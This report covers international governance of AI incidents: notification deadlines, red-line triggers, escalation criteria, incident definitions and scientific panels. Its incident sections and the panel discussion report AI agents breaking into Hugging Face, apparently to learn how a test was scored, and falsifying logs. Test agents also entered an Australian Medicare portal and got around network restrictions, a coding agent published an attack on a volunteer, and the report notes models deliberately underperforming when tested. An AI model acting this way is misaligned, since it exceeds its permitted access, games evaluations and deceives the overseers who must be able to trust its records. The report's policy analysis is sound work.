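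A notification deadline works only if the clock starts early enough. Suppose a company investigates for 72 hours before telling its government, officials take 48 hours to assess the report, and the treaty then allows them 24 hours to notify other states. The warning arrives six days after the company noticed something wrong, even though the government met its deadline. The accord should therefore start the clock at the developer's first reasonable suspicion, and the domestic reporting rules that Triolo considers necessary would have to do the same.

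The first notice should briefly state which system is involved, when the incident began, which networks the system has reached and whether it is still running. A second could explain how the system got out, whether anyone has copied its weights and which attempts to stop it have failed. Experience with COVID-19 suggests that the sender must also state what it does not yet know, because other governments may otherwise read silence about a danger as evidence that there is none.

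The country under attack would often need help other than experts at the scene, such as a third state switching off a rented server or preserving its records. The accord could let that state refuse, as the nuclear convention does, but should require an answer within hours. Foreign engineers working inside a power company would also see much that they could exploit later, so the confidentiality clause should let them use it only for the emergency. Network addresses and signs of intrusion need looser rules, because a government has to pass them to its hospitals and banks.

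Neither nuclear convention authorises emergency restrictions. Under the health regulations WHO can issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. An AI accord could similarly let its parties suspend a model or restrict the use of a cluster for a renewable period, perhaps 30 days.

### Red lines as triggers

A red line is an AI use, behaviour or level of risk that governments agree in advance not to accept. Wilkinson and colleagues want to build red lines into the dormant treaty, so that crossing one activates a particular protocol and governments don't have to negotiate whether the event is serious enough. For example, evidence that someone was using a model to design a biological weapon would activate a duty to report the threat.

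The best-known list of candidates comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its examples cover both what people may use AI for and what AI systems may do, though the campaign does not endorse particular lines.

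The Call treats red lines as prohibitions, with national regulators and an international body to check compliance. A trigger for an accord has to be more concrete, because officials can argue for months over whether a system is "capable of" replicating itself, while a copy running on someone else's server is a specific event that can be dated. The table uses five of the Call's examples to suggest events that might activate an accord. The events and difficulties are illustrations, not part of the Call.

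| Red line | Possible activating event | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | An agent outside its developer's control enters a power network | It may look like a human attack |
| No self-replication without authorisation | Investigators find an unauthorised copy of a model | A thief may have made the copy |
| No system that people cannot shut down immediately | An attempted shutdown fails | The developer may be the only witness |
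| No help in developing weapons of mass destruction | Police link a weapons plot to a model | The evidence may appear months later |
| No delegation of nuclear launch authority | A state learns that a rival has delegated it | The rival will not report itself |

The wording of the red lines determines how often the accord would be activated. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists breaking into computer systems as an example of what a red line should forbid. Under that version, the Hugging Face break-in would have activated the accord. Under the Call's version, which concerns critical infrastructure, it might not have. A low threshold gives officials practice, but it could also lead them to ignore alarms.

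Someone also has to notice when the line is crossed. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that governments register models and training runs above set thresholds. It came from scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that includes Chinese and Western researchers. With a register, officials would at least know which developer to contact.

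By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Call wanted. One of its suggested lines concerns lethal autonomous weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that talks on these weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November with a decision to spend two more years on a possible accord. The 22 leaders in the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) wanted states to explore a UN institution that would bring governments together when AI crosses defined capability thresholds, but they did not specify any thresholds. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a new one-year deadline for safeguards.

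American opposition is a large part of the problem. Days after the Call's launch, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Washington might find it easier to accept an accord that only requires states to report and consult when something has gone wrong than one that lets an international body enforce prohibitions.

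### Haste, emergency powers, concealment and speed

Wilkinson and colleagues favor drafting early mainly because rules made in a panic may be bad. They also warn that a few powerful countries may write the rules for everyone else, as they think happened after 2008, and they want international institutions to help poorer states prepare. Early drafting would reduce both problems if those states took part in it, but it would not guarantee that governments later fixed any omissions. The parties to the nuclear notification convention, for example, have never lowered its threshold.

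Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. The paper calls for judicial limits, transparency and democratic scrutiny, but it proposes no expiry date. An expiry date might not be enough, because renewal can become routine. WHO kept renewing its COVID-19 recommendations, and the emergency lasted until May 2023, though this may have been justified. An AI accord could require a larger majority for each extension, or give the decision to a body that does not exercise the powers.

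States may hide incidents because reporting them can lead other countries to impose restrictions. South Africa reported the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days other countries had banned flights from the region. A government that reports a runaway model might similarly expect foreign regulators to block its companies' products. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest joint investigations, anonymised reporting and outside monitoring of how AI systems behave through their public interfaces. Such monitoring could catch a fault in a public chatbot but would miss an experiment inside a military laboratory. The accord could also encourage reporting by providing that a notice is not an admission of liability and that parties will not impose trade penalties because of a prompt report.

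A crisis may also be over, or out of control, before diplomats can respond. On the day WannaCry spread, a security researcher stopped it by registering an internet domain, and no treaty procedure could have worked faster. The paper accepts that multilateral talks are too slow for the first response, so it relies on back-channels, national powers that activate automatically, and technical controls that developers build in beforehand. The controls include circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and kill switches, which shut a system down. Neither would stop a stolen copy whose new owner had removed them. In a very fast crisis, the accord would therefore be useful mainly after the first few hours, when governments have to find the remaining copies and decide whether they have been attacked.

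## Deciding which AI incidents call for an international response

States that agree to report AI incidents to one another must also agree on which incidents to report. A foreign government has no use for a report that a chatbot gave one customer bad advice. If states report too much, serious cases get overlooked, and if they report too little, they won't have the information they need to use a hotline or crisis accord. The most detailed proposal for deciding which incidents qualify is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society. It gives officials eight criteria to apply in a fixed order but leaves open which institution would apply them.

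### Definitions already in use

In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system causes actual harm, directly or indirectly, through the way people develop or use it or because it malfunctions. It is a serious incident if, for example, someone dies. The OECD defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In 2025 it added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the harm, the people affected and the system involved. Countries can use the framework to make their reports comparable, but it does not require anyone to report.

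The EU AI Act does require providers to report serious incidents, which it defines much as the OECD does. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The article will therefore probably have little effect before then. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines in days.

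California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident" partly in terms of "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

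| Definition | What it covers | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | None |
| OECD serious incident | Death, or serious harm of the same kinds | None |
| OECD hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident | None |
| EU AI Act serious incident (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
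| EU Code of Practice (most capable general-purpose models) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for others |
| California critical safety incident | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

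If a thief copies a frontier model's weights but has not yet used them, a developer that has signed the Code must report the theft within five days. In California the theft is not a critical safety incident until it results in death or injury, and the developer may never learn of either because it cannot see what the thief does with the copy. The OECD would probably class the theft as a hazard. California's definition can, however, cover a model that deceives its developer outside a test before anyone is harmed, while the EU Act's definition requires a harm or a breach of rights.

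Under these definitions, developers also need only report incidents to a domestic or EU regulator. A developer that reports to California or EU authorities has met its duty, even if the victims are in Australia.

### How nuclear safety and public health decide

The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. It has seven levels, from an anomaly at level 1 to a major accident at level 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Raters consider the effect on people and the environment, the damage inside the facility and the failure of safeguards. An event that harms nobody can still reach level 3 if almost no safeguards remained to prevent an accident.

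The scale is for telling the public how bad an event is. The convention adopted after Chernobyl requires a state to notify its neighbours when a release may cross a border, whatever the event's rating. The Fukushima accident of March 2011 shows why it is sensible to separate notification from rating, since neighbouring countries could not have waited for the final rating. Japan's regulator first rated the accident at level 4, raised it to level 5 a week after the tsunami, and settled on level 7 only after a month.

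Officials use the four-question test in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations to decide whether to notify WHO of a health event. The test favours notification because any two positive answers are enough, which covers 11 of the 16 possible combinations. Countries must report even a mild infection if nobody recognises it and it is likely to cross a border, but they need not report a serious outbreak of a familiar disease if it is unlikely to spread abroad or disrupt trade.

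Officials can apply the test before they know the cause. They skip it for smallpox and the other diseases that states must always report.

Deciding whom to tell about an AI incident should be separate from judging how severe it is. If a faulty diagnostic model kills twenty patients in one hospital, the harm is severe, but the national health authorities may be able to deal with it alone. If a model is stolen, other governments need to know at once, even if nobody has been harmed, because the thief could use it anywhere.

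### The eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues began with EU and Californian law and with the rules for handling incidents in public health, nuclear safety, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and disaster relief. They kept criteria that were relevant to the decision to escalate, had a precedent in another field and were reasonably practical to apply with incomplete information. They then arranged the criteria in a flowchart and tried it on ten past events. Governments can adjust the threshold values to suit their tolerance for risk without changing the flowchart's questions.

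An assessment ends in one of three ways. "Escalate" means mobilising several countries, "alert" means sharing information or offering help, and "discard" means no international action. The table summarises the criteria and adds the main information each requires.

| Criterion | Possible result | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Discard if not; if unclear, continue while investigating | Records of what the system did |
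| 2. Is the system in scope? | Continue, since no field is excluded | Where the system was in use |
| 3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? | Escalate | The developer's records of weapons assistance, stolen weights and its control over the system |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess related incidents together | Incident reports from several developers |
| 5. Has severe harm occurred? | Escalate at level 4 or 5 of a five-level scale | Deaths, losses and other effects, which the developer often cannot see |
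| 6. Does the spread of harm call for coordination? | Escalate or alert | Countries and systems exposed, and each country's ability to respond |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | Escalate | What people can restore, and who depends on it |
| 8. Was there a serious near miss? | Alert if other systems may share the flaw | How the harm was averted, and how similar systems work |

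Criterion 3 works like WHO's list of diseases exempt from the test. It has three triggers: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer has no confirmed way to correct or shut down a system. In each case there is little time to act, severe harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the eventual damage, so waiting for confirmed harm would defeat the purpose.

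Under criterion 4, assessors look for a common cause behind incidents that seem minor individually. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or training data, and 60 days for a shared setting, such as companion chatbots. They look back 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, because that takes longer to notice. The idea comes partly from EU financial regulation, which requires banks to group related computer failures over six months. A single developer can reliably check only for technical causes, so the other two searches need a central body with access to industry-wide reports.

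The severity test in criterion 5 fits poorly with the framework's purpose. Gomez and colleagues want international action only where a national response is insufficient, so they treat a severe incident that one country can handle as a domestic matter. But their flowchart escalates any harm at level 4 without checking whether it concerns another country. Deaths in a single hospital could therefore set off an international mobilisation. Sending severe cases on to criterion 6 would fix this, perhaps with an automatic alert so that other countries can check their own systems.

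Criterion 6 deals with the spread of harm. Assessors escalate a case if they have confirmed harm in two or more countries. If harm is still spreading from one country, they examine how it spreads. A flaw can pass to every product built on the same model, people can copy a harmful technique, or AI systems can amplify one another's errors. If the path crosses a border, assessors escalate the case when containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise issue an alert.

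Irreversible harm can also matter abroad after it has stopped spreading, which is the subject of criterion 7. Assessors ask whether anyone can halt the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the effects on society. At each stage $D$ is the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 for full recovery to 1 for none. If the developer has permanently lost control, $D$ is 1 for every later stage. Gomez and colleagues put the total impairment at

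$$I = (C \times N \times D) + C_r$$

where $C$ is the cost for each affected person or organisation, $N$ is how many there are, and $C_r$ is the cost of reaching a new working state. To use invented numbers, if corrupted training data costs 200 firms $50,000 each and 40 percent of the damage is permanent, the first term is $4 million.

Nobody knows $D$ on the first day, so assessors use the highest value that the early evidence allows. In the example, they would assume $D = 1$ and a loss of $10 million until they learned more. The reasoning, which comes from environmental economics, is that treating an incident as minor can permanently eliminate options, whereas an overcautious first rating can be revised. However, early evidence rarely rules out permanent damage, so many incidents will start with $D$ close to 1. The decision then depends on whether the damage has consequences abroad, and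 the first country to investigate may know little about that.

### Results on ten past incidents

Under the framework, five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The framework worked best on separate events with a clear cause. In September 2025, for example, hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to break into critical infrastructure in several countries. The case was rated level 4 for severity. None of the immediate triggers applied, because Anthropic had kept control of the model.

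Harm that builds up from many small events was much harder to score. At the peak in January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were producing about 6,700 sexualised images of real people an hour, some of them of children. Gomez and colleagues put the combined severity at level 3 in one part of the paper and at 4 to 5 in another. A duty officer is unlikely to settle on a score overnight if the scale's designers could not. Gomez and colleagues admit that the scale is close to useless for psychological harm and manipulation, because it relies on tangible outcomes such as deaths and financial losses. It also has no adjustment for child victims.

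Some harms occur continuously. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the figure does not establish that ChatGPT caused them. If assessors treat this as spreading harm, they will have to escalate it every week under criterion 6, and governments will soon ignore the escalations. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and react when losses rise above a set tolerance. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things.

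The time windows failed for four linked incidents in a Russian influence campaign, which investigators connected only months or years later through French government analysis, journalism and media audits. Three of the four had left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. The search for common causes also missed the most useful link, a shared adversary.

The treatment of military AI is inconsistent. Criterion 2 excludes no field, yet the test discarded reports about Israel's AI targeting systems because they were military. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that this was probably the most severe case in the set and suggest referring such incidents to another body. They also consider a "hold for investigation" result for suspected weapons plots in which AI's role is unknown. Criterion 6 requires assessors to know whether a country can cope alone, but no one collects that information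 for AI. A possible model is the WHO system in which states assess their own capacity to handle outbreaks each year.

The same team designed the framework, chose the incidents and scored them, and there is no agreed list of correct answers to compare with theirs. The exercise is good evidence of where the questions are hard to answer, but much weaker evidence of how often officials would reach the right decision, which is why the team wants exercises with policymakers and developers.

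### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

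Until 20 July, an assessor might have had little confidence that AI caused the breach. Criterion 1 would have kept the case open while investigators looked for evidence. Criterion 3 depends on whether OpenAI had a confirmed ability to stop the agents. For a week after the attack, OpenAI had not identified the agents as its own, so it could hardly have confirmed that it was able to stop them. On this reading, the breach called for immediate escalation, regardless of the damage.

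OpenAI could reply that it was able to switch off its own test at any time. Gomez and colleagues accepted a similar argument about a coding agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its work, finding no trigger because the developer could still intervene. The word "confirmed" favours escalation in the Hugging Face case, because being able to switch off a test does little good if the company does not know it needs to. If an assessor disagreed, the breach would probably still lead to an alert as a near miss, because other developers run similar tests.

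It is less clear how the legal definitions apply. If nobody was hurt, California's law would cover the breach only as deception of the developer. The agents falsified logs during an evaluation, but the law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception. A regulator would still have to find that the agents' conduct materially increased catastrophic risk. If the EU Code applied to the model, OpenAI would have had five days, until 25 July, to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

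The Medicare incident began earlier, on 18 June, when OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on the date in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it. Even 10 days is twice the EU Code's five-day limit. The report would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI found out on 26 August or later, and access without injury is probably not a critical safety incident there anyway.

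The framework handles this case badly. Suppose the agents saw medical records and then left. The harm is in one country and no longer spreading, so criterion 6 does not apply. A breach of medical privacy is irreversible, but it may have no consequences outside Australia, in which case criterion 7 does not apply either. Unless the severity reaches level 4, the incident can then trigger at most a near-miss alert, even though Australia needed to know that an American company's agents had entered an Australian government system.

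Criterion 6 depends on how many countries are harmed, regardless of whether the developer is in a different one. Gomez and colleagues list a country's inability to compel a foreign developer as a reason for an alert, but the flowchart has no step for this once the harm has stopped. It would help to add a rule that requires notifying a country whenever a foreign developer's AI system causes harm or enters a protected network there, whatever the severity.

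The two incidents might also have counted as a pattern. They happened 23 days apart, within the 30-day window for incidents with a shared technical cause, and they would have shared one if the agents used the same model or testing setup. Nobody could have connected them in July because OpenAI did not yet know about the June incident. By mid-August, a search of the previous 30 days would have missed both. The 30 days should therefore be measured between the incidents themselves, and the check should be repeated when an old incident is discovered.

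### Under-reporting, vague terms and commercial secrecy

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from journalists, social media and lawsuits, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025. Public databases have the same gaps as these sources. The OECD's incident monitor relies on news reports, and over a third of recent incidents in the AI Incident Database have no known developer, so nobody can check whether those incidents share a cause.

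Companies have reasons to stay quiet, and the law lets them do so about many near misses. Neither the EU Act nor California's law requires companies to report a near miss separately. Under the EU Code, a near miss may reach the AI Office only as part of a report on another, serious incident, possibly as late as 60 days after that incident is resolved. The Future Society recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and a voluntary channel for near misses and early warnings. It also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and voiding any non-disclosure agreement that a company uses to stop staff from telling the authorities about a hazard.

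People in aviation report near misses partly because investigation is kept separate from blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. One suggestion from the London discussion was strict liability for some serious AI incidents, under which victims would not have to prove fault. This could make developers more careful, but a company that expects to pay damages regardless of fault has more reason to hide what happened. Governments could reduce that incentive by barring the use of prompt reports as evidence in court, while letting victims sue on evidence from elsewhere.

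Vague terms give companies another way to avoid reporting without clearly breaking the law. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer applying this on a night shift would need a list of those obligations and some sign in the company's data that a breach had occurred. Gomez and colleagues recommend that lawyers and developers agree in advance on measurable substitutes for such terms. For unauthorised access, these might be the type of network entered and the number of personal records exposed. Companies may be tempted to report figures just below a fixed threshold, so the legal definition should still apply alongside the substitute.

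Company thresholds can fail in the same way. OpenAI closed a ChatGPT user's account over violent content but did not tell the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The framework also excluded this case, because AI could have helped detect the danger but had not been shown to be a cause.

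Secrecy is harder to overcome because some of it is legitimate. A developer does not want rivals to read its safety records, and details of a flaw can help attackers. Contracts also often prevent the company that built a model and the company that deployed it from seeing each other's data, so each can blame the other after an accident. The Future Society wants governments to assign minimum duties to each company in the chain and to set up national incident databases, as India has announced it will. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* suggests that developers take an easier first step by pooling summary data on the kinds of incidents they see. Summaries could reveal a fault that several models share without exposing any company's logs, but they would be too general to show that two particular break-ins had the same cause.

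None of this would have shortened the first part of the delay in the Medicare case. Every deadline in the table runs from when someone discovers an incident or connects it to a model, and OpenAI discovered nothing for at least six weeks. A reporting duty would have to come with a duty to monitor agents during tests and check their records soon after for access to outside systems. Those records would need to be stored where the agents cannot alter them, given what happened to the logs in July.

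## Scientific panels and observatories that would watch AI development

Under reporting duties, governments learn about AI systems that have already gone wrong. They would need continuous monitoring to learn what newer systems can do and what developers are preparing. Researchers proposed international bodies for this in 2023, and several bodies now do parts of the work. They can summarise published research and collect incident reports, but none of the global ones can make a company hand over an unreleased model for testing.

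### The Global AI Observatory

Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, argued that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand, and that much of the most important work on AI is deliberately secret. They gave their observatory six tasks:

1. Keep a global database of incidents in a standard format, including each system's purpose and details of its training and testing.
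2. Keep a register of the AI systems with the largest effects, judged by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and what is at stake. Ideally, the observatory would also set rules for giving outsiders access to models.
3. Pool basic data on spending, locations and uses.
4. Run working groups on AI's effects on jobs, education, the media and health care.
5. Offer governments options for regulation, including model laws.
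6. Publish an annual report on the state of AI, with forecasts for technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

The model for the observatory was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988 to give governments a scientific basis for climate policy. As at the IPCC, member organisations would nominate contributors. The observatory would concentrate on facts and leave decisions to governments. It would have to work much faster than the IPCC, with quick assessments of new developments and contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens.

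It is less clear how the observatory would get its information. The proposal would not require companies or states to register systems or report incidents. Mulgan and colleagues suggest encouraging whistleblowers, as the US government does with generous rewards. Only this part of the plan could bring out information against a company's wishes, and it depends on an employee knowing about a problem and being willing to risk their career to report it.

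The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) called for an observatory supported by consultations on standards and good practice. In October 2023, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues suggested a panel to inform policymakers and the public in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Two of them, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI companies at the time, so at least some developers had little concern about a body that only informs.

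### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The closest equivalent to the observatory is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created the panel and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August.

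The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the members. It approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel still includes two American and two Chinese experts.

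The panel's job is to synthesise existing research in one annual report, with shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. Its work must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and it may not cover military AI. Members can consult outside experts informally, but the resolution does not oblige any government or company to answer the panel. The panel has no guaranteed budget of its own. The UN supports it from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions.

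The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027. The preliminary report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before making important decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it. The panel also found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share.

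Between May and July, for example, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests were getting around network restrictions, but nobody had disclosed this when the panel published. Even with a right to question OpenAI, the panel would not have learned about the Medicare access, because the company had not yet discovered it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject on 21 September in a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In it, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

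The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not investigate the break-in itself. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. It reviews practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options but recommends none, and it does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. The brief gave governments an explanation from outside the company responsible, but the underlying facts came mostly from the companies and from an evaluator that OpenAI had given access.

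The Global Dialogue is a discussion forum that meets for up to two days a year. The first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. CADE's list of recurring themes includes unequal access to AI, computing capacity, human rights and the protection of children, but not loss of control, which is unsurprising because most delegations come from countries without a frontier developer. At the second Dialogue, planned for New York in May 2027, the co-chairs are due to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

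### The Safety Report, the OECD monitor and the safety institutes

The *International AI Safety Report* is older and narrower than the UN panel. The 30 nations at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain commissioned it, and 96 experts led by Bengio published the first edition on 29 January 2025. Governments nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text. They published a "Key Update" in October 2025 and a second edition in early 2026. Like the UN panel, they mainly review published work, and no company has to answer their questions.

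The two bodies overlap considerably. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for both the evidence dilemma and the dependence on developers' goodwill. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than it might seem. The UN panel covers a broader range of subjects, and the whole General Assembly appointed its members.

OECD staff run an AI incident monitor that gathers news reports of incidents and hazards. It can pick up a case on the day it reaches the press, without waiting for a government to file anything. However, it covers only what journalists have reported, so it could not have recorded the Medicare access in June. It probably also undercounts incidents in countries with a weak or government-controlled press. News stories rarely include the details of training and testing that Mulgan and colleagues wanted in their database.

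Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China was not among them. Each government appoints and funds its own institute, and the network helps them compare methods and run joint tests. Some national institutes can see much more of AI development than any of the other bodies. For example, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024. The companies agreed to the tests voluntarily, and an institute may not be able to share what it learns with the rest of the network.

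| Body | Who appoints it | What it can see | Who must answer its questions | How often it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | Published research and voluntary disclosures | Nobody | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers; the chair leads the writers | Mainly published research | Nobody | About yearly, with updates |
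| OECD incident monitor | OECD staff run it | News reports | Nobody | Continuously |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Each government appoints its own institute | What members choose to share; some test unreleased models | Nobody, though some members have domestic powers | No fixed schedule |

### Access to unreleased models

Summarising research takes expertise and time but doesn't require anyone's permission. Incident data is harder to get, though governments can require companies to report incidents under domestic law. Testing an unreleased model depends on access from the developer, which controls the only copies.

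Testers need deeper access to a model than its customers will have. The UN panel warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and may then deliberately perform worse in assessments of dangerous abilities. One way to check for this is to train a separate program to read the model's internal activity and judge whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity. Testers may also want a version without safeguards, since someone who stole the model would probably remove them.

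If the UN panel asked a Californian developer for two weeks' access to its next model, the company could refuse, and the panel could not compel it. The General Assembly cannot legislate for companies, and its resolution does not ask their home governments to help. Under the present rules, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, can do little more than ask for cooperation. After the September brief, he encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

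The EU comes closest to an international right of access. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and the European Commission can fine providers that refuse access. But the Act is one jurisdiction's law for companies that sell in its market. It is doubtful that the Act would cover a model that an American company trained and used only in its own offices, where the 2026 incidents began.

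A treaty could create a wider right of access if its parties promised to make their companies admit testers. It would have little effect unless both the United States and China joined, and the United States voted against appointing even a panel that reads published papers. National institutes could take the smaller step of sending the panel summaries of their test results. This would not require international inspectors, but the panel would have to rely on tests it could not repeat, and China might not believe American results.

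### How far the climate comparison holds

The IPCC also reviews published papers rather than doing original research, which works because most climate evidence is public. Weather stations, ships and satellites in many countries take measurements, so scientists can check a rival country's figures against their own. By contrast, 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, according to the UN panel. Outsiders can often test these models after release, but they cannot see models still in development.

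The IPCC completed six assessments between 1990 and 2023, at intervals of five to nine years. AI changes much faster than that. The UN panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If $T$ is the doubling time and $\Delta$ the time between two reports, both in months, the length grows between reports by a factor of

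$$g = 2^{\Delta / T}$$

Tasks would become 3.3 to 8 times as long between two annual reports. Over a six-year climate cycle, the factor $g$ would be more than 1,200 even at the slower rate, if the trend lasted that long. The panel's September brief came out 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and $g$ for that period is only about 1.2 to 1.5 on the same assumptions. Short briefs on single events can therefore keep up with the trend in a way that the annual report cannot.

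Counts of new models also show how much can change between reports. The UN panel reports 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from elsewhere, or about two a week. Few were at the frontier, but at that rate more than 70 would have appeared between the first Safety Report and its October update. The OECD monitor is fast enough to keep up, and institutes can test a model before its release, so access is a bigger problem for them than timing.

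The comparison is more useful for understanding the relationship between scientists and governments. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow and can weaken the wording, but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The UN's AI panel doesn't need this approval, so it can publish a brief within weeks, but a government that dislikes the brief can more easily ignore it. Publishing without approval is probably the better choice for a technology that develops this quickly.

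The IPCC also writes the methods that countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. An AI panel could similarly recommend standard tests and a common format for incident reports. Governments could then require companies to use them, and the panel would receive comparable results without entering a laboratory.

### Whether an observatory should trigger action

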